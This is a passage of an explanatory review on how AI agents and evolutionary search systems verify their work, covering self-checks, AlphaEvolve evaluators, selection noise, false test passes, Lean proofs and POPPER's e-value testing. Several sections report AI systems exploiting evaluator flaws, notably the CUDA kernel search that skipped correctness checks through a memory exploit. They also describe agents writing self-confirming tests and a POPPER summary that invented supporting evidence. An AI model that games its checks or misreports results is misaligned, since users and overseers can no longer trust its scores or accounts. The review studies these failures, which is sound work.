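On Terminal-Bench, the new method raised success by 9.74 to 16.85 points. Whole-run imitation helped less and did considerable harm on SWE-bench Verified.

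A further experiment, with Qwen3.5-9B as the student, tested whether it matters which model writes the first solution. GLM-5.2 did the checking in both cases. Training on checks of the student's own solutions gave 33.3% success, compared with 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had also written the solutions. Results varied by one to two points between runs, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

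On average, the work after the first solution contributed 7.2 points more than before training, and the first solutions improved by 5.5 points, even though the student models had never trained on writing them. Luo and colleagues do not separate better error detection from better repair, so it is unclear whether the trained models' checks became more trustworthy when they found no errors.

### Revising on doubt and revising on evidence

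Checking raises success only if the revisions it triggers fix more solutions than they break. The change in the success rate is

change = (1 − b) × d × r − b × f × h

The first term covers wrong solutions, where d is the share that the check flags and r is the share of those that the agent repairs. The second covers correct solutions, where f is the share that the check flags by mistake and h is the share of those that the revision breaks. With Luo and colleagues' averages, the first term is about 21 points, and the second can't exceed 3 points even if revision breaks every correct solution that was flagged. At a base rate of 90%, the same check could add only 3 points through repairs and would put almost 9 at risk. The success rate would fall if revisions broke more than about a third of the correct solutions that the check flagged.

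Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, a workshop paper from the ICML machine learning conference, compared two triggers for revision in models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The first was uncertainty, which a probe on the model's internal values measured by estimating how much repeated samples would differ in behaviour. If the estimate was too high, the model wrote a new program, up to five times. The second was verification, where the model wrote new programs until one passed the test cases or it had made five attempts.

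| Model | Benchmark | First program | Revised on uncertainty | Revised on test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| | BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| | BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| | BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

Revision triggered by uncertainty lowered accuracy in five of the six settings. An abstract on the conference's website gives this count as 11 of 12, but the paper's tables contain only these six comparisons. Revision based on test results raised accuracy in all six, by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench.

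The probe's estimates correlated only weakly with correctness, so the system also discarded many working programs. The model generated the first program from its most probable tokens but sampled the replacements randomly, with no information about what to fix. The only improvement came where just 18% of first programs worked, so there were few working programs to lose. The HumanEval figures are imprecise because they come from 31 problems, and the losses amount to one to three problems each.

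The comparison favours verification more than real work would, because the system kept trying until a program passed the test cases and so received information that evaluators normally hide. With a perfect test, f is zero and revision can never do harm. An agent that writes its own tests would gain less, and the studies by Luo and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues suggest that it could gain much less.

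### When another check costs more than it gains

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, reran four models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with prompts that led them to write more or fewer new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 per model, and no change was statistically significant, but the amount of computation changed substantially for three of the models. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result applies only to the value of additional tests.

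*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass et al., 2026) gives the most detailed record of failed self-checks. The Vestrum system improves an agent's harness, the software around the model that controls what it looks up, records and checks. The system proposes changes, tries them on a few long tasks and keeps those that raise the score without using too many resources. Across five kinds of work, it kept none of the checks that reviewed every finished answer.

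Two of these checks reviewed answers to questions about long records. On AMA-Bench, which covers the histories of tool-using agents, the check rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 and making 9 wrong. On LoCoMo, which covers long conversations, it changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six cases, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer could not be confirmed from the material.

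These counts are so small that chance could explain the differences. The models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also fairly weak. On LoCoMo, a version with two final-answer checks scored slightly higher overall than the version Vestrum kept. A more selective check on AMA-Bench covered only questions about counts and states, with instructions to keep an answer unless the record contradicted it. It corrected 6 wrong answers and made 4 correct answers wrong.

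On Terminal-Bench, the main problem was cost. These checks came on top of the ones that the coding agent Claude Code already runs.

| Extra check of finished work | Result | Tokens, relative to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Second model reviews the code | Found real bugs, but no additional hidden test passed | 2.1 times |
| Second model runs difficult cases | Clear gain on one task, no reliable gain across six | 3.2 times |
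| Second model writes tests meant to break the code | Gains on two tasks | 18 to 43 times |

Having the agent write and grade its own checks improved results on two tasks but worsened them on others, and used 1.9 times as many tokens. According to Vestrum's development notes, the checks were unreliable because some copied the logic of the fix, some used the program's own formula to calculate the expected answer, and the agent sometimes blamed a failure on the test.

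A check can also block good work. In UltraHorizon, a benchmark where agents work out the hidden rules of an environment, one proposed check blocked answers until the agent had gathered enough varied observations. It blocked an answer in every development episode and lowered the score by 10 points.

Vestrum did keep several checks that act earlier in a run. On AMA-Bench, the system compares each note with its source while writing it, so an error caught then cannot spread to later answers based on the note. During development, it repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. When Parashar and colleagues switched off such checks in the final tests, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1 on UltraHorizon's grid tasks and from 75.1% to 73.2% on LoCoMo. Each drop was about half of Vestrum's improvement over the original system.

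There is less evidence for early checks in programming. On Terminal-Bench, Vestrum kept a rule that blocks the first edit of an existing file until the agent has written down what must stay true and prepared a test for it. The rule never blocked an edit during development, because another part of the new harness already included instructions to do both.

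## Program search scored by execution: AlphaEvolve

The terminal agents in the previous section wrote most of their own checks, so a misreading of the task could affect both the program and the test. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a person writes the check, called an evaluator, before the search begins. The evaluator runs and scores every program the model proposes, and the system uses the scores to choose which programs to keep. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's use on open problems in mathematics and in Google's own computing. Most of the model's proposals can be bad without doing much harm, as long as the evaluator scores the good ones higher.

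### From edit to score

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the model may change, and writes an evaluation function. This function takes a program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers counting as better. If the goal is a large graph with a certain property, for example, the function runs the program, confirms that the resulting graph has the property and returns its size. The system then repeats these steps:

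1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, and a language model proposes an edit to the parent.
3. It applies the edit and runs the new program on a quick, small test.
4. If the result is promising, it runs harder and slower tests.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, where a high scorer can become a parent in a later round.

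The database also keeps some variety, because a search that only edits the current best program can get stuck.

Running the quick tests first saves a lot of computing time. Suppose a full evaluation takes ten hours and a one-minute test rejects 95% of candidates. Evaluating 1,000 candidates then takes about 517 hours instead of 10,000. However, the search loses any program that does badly on the short test but would have done well on the full one.

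In addition to scoring programs by execution, users can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the other scores or use it to discard programs.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from small models, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate one program. Novikov and colleagues got clearly worse results on two mathematical problems when they turned off evolution, so that the model always started from the same program.

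By default, AlphaEvolve and similar systems produce each candidate with a single request to a model, which can't run anything before it answers. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces that request with an agent that runs its own experiments between the formal evaluations.

### Three results and their checks

In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices, where the savings add up. The search uses approximate arithmetic, so the evaluator rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number to obtain an exact algorithm. Anyone can then confirm the result by multiplying out the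 formulas.

The second result is about how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. If the spheres have radius 1, a computer can verify the arrangement by checking that every outer sphere's centre is at distance 2 from the central sphere's centre, and that no two outer centres are closer together than 2. It can check all 175,528 pairs very quickly.

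The third result is a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A simulator scored candidate formulas on past workloads, and the engineers tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deploying it, they measured that it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have stood idle. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has approved.

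The two mathematical results will remain valid even if someone finds better ones, but they may no longer be records. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work improved on some of the results announced in May 2025 within six months. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Google Cloud repeats the data-centre figure on its product page, but that figure is harder to confirm because only Google can make the measurement.

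### What the score leaves out

AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness" (*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, a 2026 mathematics paper). The harness is the user's evaluation code, so the search also rewards programs that exploit any gap between what the code measures and what the user wants.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on some of their 67 mathematical problems. A condition such as "this function is never negative" covers infinitely many points, but an evaluator may test only some of them. A program can then get a high score with a function that dips below zero between the tested points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, calls such gains "meaningless progress". Its example is a program that returns an unexpected type of data, which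 causes the evaluation function to wrongly give it a high score.

Even a perfect evaluator leaves some questions open. A score of 593 proves that 593 spheres fit, but it doesn't show whether 594 would. A program that works for every tested size may fail at an untested one. When the score comes from a noisy measurement, such as running time or a trained model's accuracy, the highest score is partly due to luck.

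### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose 20 programs are equally good, with a true score of 70. Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single program's measured score is right on average, but the highest of the 20 is not, because choosing the maximum favours programs with lucky measurements. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent for each program, then

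expected excess of the winner = σ × eₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and eₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 20, eₙ is 1.87, so the winner's score is about 3.7 points too high on average. It averages 73.7, although no program's true score is above 70.

| Programs compared | Average excess of the winner, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
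| 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of programs, but a long search compares thousands of them. Averaging four measurements of each program halves the noise and therefore the excess, to 1.9 points for 20 programs. Measuring only the winner again, on fresh data, takes fewer measurements. The new score is right on average because it wasn't used to choose the winner.

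In a real search, some programs are better than others. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of 20 programs has a measured score about 5.3 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. A user who reports the measured lead therefore reports twice the real improvement.

### Validation and test scores in machine-learning agents

Agents that build machine-learning models face this problem constantly. They compare their attempts on validation data set aside from the training data, but evaluators judge the final model on hidden test data. MLE-bench, the usual benchmark, consists of 75 past contests from the website Kaggle and awards medals by comparing an agent's test score with the human contestants' scores.

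*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports 24-hour runs of several search methods on 22 of these contests. For an agent called AIDE, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising throughout, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Choosing each agent's final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real system could gain that much from better selection, because the highest test score is partly due to luck. But for two of the four agents, this change alone was enough to match a search guided by test scores throughout, which means those agents had already found better programs and failed to pick them.

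Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting, meaning the programs had adapted to quirks of the validation data. *AIRA2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), attributes it instead to how performance was measured. Earlier, each program split the data in its own way and reported its own score, so a program with an easy split looked better than it was, like the lucky winner among the 20 programs above. The new system uses one fixed split for all programs, hides the answers from the agent and computes the scores in a separate environment. It also keeps another part of the data for choosing the final program. The table shows the average percentage of human contestants that the agent beat.

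| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Programs report their own scores | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed split with hidden answers | 71.8% | 76.0% |

With the fixed split, the agent kept improving for three days. Choosing the final program on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, so the agent had probably not overfit the search data much. Scores on a shared split still depend partly on luck, but much of that luck affects all programs alike and cancels out when the system compares them.

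Newer agents still submit solutions that score below their best attempt, and the size of this gap depends on how they work. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested the open model GLM-5.2 on MLE-bench for 24 hours per task. When it made many independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, it finished 6.8 percentile points below its best attempt. When it worked in one long session, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov et al. suggest that an agent in a single session reuses the same validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare.

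True overfitting also occurs, especially when there is little validation data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could test its ideas on results from six models. Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the improvement did not carry over to a seventh model that the agent never saw, where the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

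AlphaEvolve has had a milder version of the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used it to design probes that read a language model's internal values. The evolved probes improved less on test data than they had during the search. When Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a routine for training Gemini, they guarded against this by using half of the recorded input sizes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The new version was 23% faster on average.

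### Why more attempts cannot fix a weak test

Many coding systems use a simpler search, in which the model writes programs until one passes the tests. If the tests are weak, some wrong programs also pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that more attempts can't remove these false passes.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and passing, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 60% chance of failing. The system returns the first program that passes.

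| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

In every row, three quarters of the returned programs are correct. That share is the probability that a program is correct given that it passed, the same quantity as for the clean checks of terminal agents. It doesn't depend on how many programs failed earlier, so extra attempts only make it more likely that the system returns something. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will beat this system however many attempts the system gets.

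The outcome also depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, each returned program is worth 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 on average, and the user would be better off not running the system.

Stroebl and colleagues had each model write at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem. They ran the programs on the benchmark's original tests, then checked those that passed against the much larger HumanEval+ test suite. The original tests have gaps, which also distort calibration figures, so some incorrect programs passed. These false passes made up a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

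The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, unlike in the simple example. A model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a wrong program is more likely to pass. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. These models are now old, and stronger ones should produce fewer false passes, but the ceiling exists for any model whose wrong programs sometimes pass.

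Evolutionary search may be more vulnerable to false passes than resampling is. Resampling generates each program independently, so the share of false passes on a given problem stays constant. In an evolutionary search, a wrong program with a high score becomes a parent, and the model writes variations on it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. The company's project page lists speedups of up to 381 times for single operations, while the median over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times. Outside analysts then tried and failed to verify the claimed speedups.

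In a correction quoted in the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that in a number of cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Some of the reported speedups therefore came from a fault in the evaluator. A kernel that skips part of the work can be extremely fast, and without a working correctness check it gets an excellent score.

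Such a fault can determine the result of a search even if edits rarely exploit it. If one edit in 1,000 happens to exploit it, a search that tries 5,000 edits has a 99.3% chance of finding it at least once. The resulting program may then get the highest score and become a parent. An extreme score therefore deserves more suspicion than a moderate one.

Measuring the winning program again corrects for luck, but a faulty evaluator will give it the same inflated score every time. Detecting that fault requires a different kind of check. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a central routine in language models, by 32%. The evaluator compared every edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

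### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker such as Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof, can provide that kind of guarantee without relying on an expert to follow the argument. Barring bugs, the checker never passes an invalid proof, so false passes no longer limit how much resampling can help. If a system tries a million proofs and only one passes, that proof is as certain as if it had been the first attempt.

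Georgiev and colleagues took one AlphaEvolve result all the way from a score to a proof. The problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every possible direction, and the aim is to make them as small as possible. The space is a finite grid with p points along each of three axes, where p is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. AlphaEvolve searched for a program that builds a small Kakeya set for any p, and the evaluator scored each program on many large primes.
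2. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, derived a formula for the size of the sets and a written proof. The researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes for several primes.
3. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, and Lean checked it.

For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the result is that a Kakeya set needs at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points

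For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The score in the first step covers only the primes that the evaluator tried, and the comparison in the second step adds only a few more measurements. The Lean proof covers all of the infinitely many primes of this kind.

The method did not carry over to four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a good construction there too, but the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with measured sizes. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

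By late 2026, AI systems were producing Lean proofs on a much larger scale, as in OpenAI's October release, and mathematicians could rely on those proofs without first following every step.

They still have to check that each formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the Lean definition of a Kakeya set accidentally left out all the directions that lie along one plane. A smaller set could then satisfy the definition, and Lean would correctly accept a proof about it, although the set would not solve the original problem. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Rerunning the checker does not catch these errors, so someone who knows the problem has to read the theorem and every definition it uses, which is usually far less text than the proof.

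## POPPER: testing a hypothesis with a limit on false positives

No program can verify a claim about genes or economies for every case, as Lean can for a theorem, but statistics can limit how often false claims pass. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system named after the philosopher of science Karl Popper that lets the user set this limit in advance. Language models design and run the tests, and a fixed formula combines the results and determines whether the claim passes.

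### From a hypothesis to a number

One of the paper's examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein of the immune system. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2 production. Popper argued that scientists cannot prove a theory and can only try to refute it. POPPER applies this idea to the null hypothesis and counts its refutation as support for the original hypothesis. A false positive, or Type-I error, occurs when the system rejects a true null hypothesis.

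POPPER works in rounds:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable implication. For example, if ZAP70 has nothing to do with IL-2, its activity across tissues should not follow that of genes in the IL-2 pathway. The agent sees how the data tables are laid out but not the data, and it criticises and revises its own proposal.
2. A relevance checker, which is a language model with a scoring guide, rates how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, from 0.1 to 1. In the published runs, a score of 0.8 was enough, while 0.6 sent the design agent back to propose another test.
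3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the user's limit on the false positive rate, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it starts another round, until it runs out of its allowed number of tests.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is valid if, under the null hypothesis, Pr(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and a large one is evidence against it. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

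The conversion uses a constant κ between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ−1)

If the null hypothesis is true and p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average of e is the integral of κp^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1. The published runs match κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 1 then becomes an e-value of 0.5, 0.25 becomes 1, and 0.0025 becomes 10. With α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10, so a single test is enough only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. That is forty times stricter than the usual cut-off of 0.1, but in exchange POPPER is free to add tests and stop at any time.

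### Why the false positive rate stays below α

Let Eᵢ be the product after i rounds. Under the null hypothesis, the next e-value averages at most 1 whatever happened before, so the product cannot be expected to grow:

average of Eᵢ, given the data so far = Eᵢ₋₁ × (average of eᵢ, given the data so far) ≤ Eᵢ₋₁

A gambler in a fair game cannot raise the expected winnings by choosing when to leave. In the same way, the product averages at most 1 when POPPER stops, even though the system stops as soon as the evidence looks good. A non-negative number that averages at most 1 can't reach 10 more than 10% of the time, because those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, this is Markov's inequality:

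Pr(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (average of E) ≤ α

Ordinary p-values offer no such protection. An agent that runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.1 will accept a false hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### The ZAP70 run

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Product | Total printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
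| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity follow that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | none | none | 2.67 | none |
| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 61.5 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no result, and the final printed total is half the product of the other three e-values. According to the paper, the system records a failed experiment and moves on, which would leave the product unchanged. The printed total is instead consistent with counting a failed test as p = 1, which halves the product. That happened in another published run, on the gene LCP2, where the agent reported a p-value of 1 for a test it could not perform. The total for ZAP70 is well above 10 with or without the halving, so the decision is the same. Halving the product cannot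 raise the false positive rate, but it makes true hypotheses harder to confirm.

### Three assumptions and what enforces them

The proof depends on three assumptions, and only the last is fully under the control of ordinary program code.

| Assumption | Meaning | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true as well | The design agent's self-criticism and the relevance checker |
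| Valid evidence | Each e-value averages at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given the data used before | The design agent can't see the data, and the execution agent has to choose and run a correct analysis |
| Stopping | The decision to stop depends only on data already used | The program, which compares the product with 1/α |

The published runs show how the implication assumption can fail. For LCP2, the decisive p-value of 0.00008 came from a test of whether the gene is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. A gene can be active there for reasons unrelated to IL-2, so this test can succeed even if the main null hypothesis is true. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent dropped almost the same test for that reason. In the LCP2 run, both the design agent and the relevance checker approved the test. Without it, the product would have been 0.41 instead of 22.7. Huang and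 colleagues present the run as a success because LCP2 does regulate IL-2.

The assumption of valid evidence requires new data in each round. Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, states in the slides *POPPER* that no raw data from one round goes into the next. But in the published run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity, and two started from the same correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2. The final product of 20.9 therefore includes some evidence more than once.

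The strict conversion limits the damage. Suppose each of n tests simply repeated the first p-value. The product would reach 10 if

p ≤ 0.25 × 10^(−2/n)

For five tests, the most that POPPER ran on the gene hypotheses, this gives a false positive rate of 9.95%, just below the limit. For ten tests, the rate is 15.8%. Reusing data is therefore more likely to produce a false positive as the number of tests grows. The calculation assumes that the repeated p-value is valid.

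This assumption also requires that the models did not learn from the data in training. That is hard to guarantee for public databases, since a model's training data may include papers based on them.

### False positives and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. The hypotheses in TargetVal are about whether particular genes regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, which are both immune signalling proteins. TargetVal's database has 22 tables with about 85 million records, and the correct answers came from laboratory screens that altered the activity of genes across the genome.

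The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling columns in the data, which breaks the relationships between them. They set α to 0.1 and ran everything five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Power is the share of true hypotheses that the system accepts.

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
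| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Without relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74% | 80% | 65% |
| Model estimates the strength of evidence | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43% | 19% | 36% |
| Single agent that reasons and runs code | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 1% | 2% |

According to the paper, POPPER stayed below the limit on all three sets. Its false positive rate of 10.3% on DiscoveryBench is slightly above the limit, but within the variation between runs. The single agent also kept false positives low, mainly because it accepted almost none of the gene hypotheses.

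Fisher's method combines p-values by adding their logarithms. It assumes the tests are independent and the researcher fixed their number in advance. POPPER's agents choose each test after seeing earlier results and stop once they have enough evidence, so neither assumption holds.

Removing the relevance checker roughly quadrupled the false positive rate on the IL-2 hypotheses, so much of the protection comes from one language model's rating of another's proposal. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposals using the same scoring guide, and their ratings correlated with the checker's at 0.55. The checker was somewhat more lenient, rating about 85% of the proposals as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for the researchers.

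Tests on shuffled data may also underestimate POPPER's false positive rate. Shuffling the activity values would erase the tendency of some genes to be more active in immune tissues, so a test like the one for LCP2 would rarely succeed. In real data, a gene unrelated to IL-2 can still be more active in those tissues.

The results also varied greatly between models.

| Model | False positives: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Power: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 |
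|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 11.6% | 69% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 9.6% | 73% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 64% | 58% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65% | 34% |

Haiku used the same formula and threshold as the other models but accepted 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses. Its decisions had an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.75 for Sonnet. Haiku's tests did not meet the theorem's assumptions, so these errors do not contradict the theorem.

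### Comparison with experts and causes of failure

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two of 18 IL-2 hypotheses, half of them true, using the same database as POPPER. They could look up programming and statistics but not the hypotheses themselves. According to Jin's slides, POPPER and the experts both accepted six of the nine true hypotheses, and their results on the nine false ones differed by one error. With so few hypotheses, the comparison could easily miss a large difference in ability. The difference in speed is clearer. POPPER was 9.7 times faster, and it ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

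Huang and colleagues also had o1 sort 128 failed runs by cause. They checked 30 of its labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent misinterpreted a p-value | 35.9% |
| The test could not provide useful evidence | 28.1% |
| The hypothesis did not imply the test | 17.2% |
| The agent ran the test incorrectly | 8.6% |
| The agent did not find the relevant data | 7.0% |

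Useless tests and missing data mostly reduce statistical power. The other three causes violate the assumptions of the proof, so they can raise the false positive rate. The published false positive for RAB39A combined two of these three causes. The design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near the gene affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, so the very small p-value it got was for a different question.

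The analysis covered only runs with a wrong decision, and it found one case of invented information. In the LCP2 run, the closing summary cited a "strong correlation" between LCP2 and IL-2 and "confirmed physical interactions" with regulatory proteins. The agent had not run the correlation test or found any such interactions. These false claims did not affect the decision, which came from the formula, but a scientist who read only the summary would have been misled about the evidence.

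### How many accepted hypotheses are true

As with the clean checks of terminal agents, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true depends on the base rate, so a false positive rate of 10% does not mean that 90% of them are true. The table uses POPPER's results on IL-2, with 58% power and a false positive rate of 8.2%.

| Out of 1,000 hypotheses | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
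|---|---|---|---|
| True and accepted | 6 | 58 | 290 |
| False but accepted | 81 | 74 | 41 |
| Share of accepted hypotheses that are true | 7% | 44% | 88% |
| True but not accepted | 4 | 42 | 210 |

Huang and colleagues warn that if every hypothesis is false, every acceptance is an error. If a model produces mostly wrong hypotheses, POPPER can shorten the list but can't make the remaining ones trustworthy.

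They suggest two stricter rules, which they did not test. Bonferroni's correction divides α by the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses, the product then has to reach 10,000 instead of 10, which keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below 10% but would reject many true hypotheses. The e-BH procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted hypotheses that are false. From M hypotheses, it accepts the k with the largest e-values if each of these is at least

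M / (k × α)

It uses the largest k that satisfies this condition. For instance, accepting 50 of 1,000 hypotheses would require each of those 50 to have an e-value of at least 200.

A hypothesis that POPPER does not accept may still be true. On the IL-2 set, POPPER did not accept 42% of the true hypotheses. The prompt for the final summary nevertheless instructs the model to report "False" whenever the evidence is insufficient.

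### P-values from newer agents

POPPER relies on language models to produce valid p-values, and Jin describes them as good at this in the 2025 slides. But in *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models often fail to do so. Their benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on statistics teaching materials. An agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical method, runs it and reports a p-value and a conclusion. The researchers compare both with an expert-reviewed analysis that they reproduced from the source.

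Many tasks contain traps that any trained statistician should notice, such as outliers or observations that are not independent. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity. It noticed the outliers but still used linear regression, which a few such points can dominate, and reported a highly significant result. A rank-based test found no significant relationship. In POPPER, such an error would produce a large e-value, and the formula cannot detect the mistake.

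Miao and colleagues then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on simulated datasets with known answers. Most of the reward depended on how close the reported p-value was to the correct one:

reward = exp(−|z(reported p) − z(correct p)|)

Here z converts a p-value into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, capped at 5. A reported p-value of 0.001 scores 0.26 out of 1 when the correct value is 0.05. The trained model did better on P-Bench than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its success rate was on average 21% higher than DeepSeek's in relative terms.

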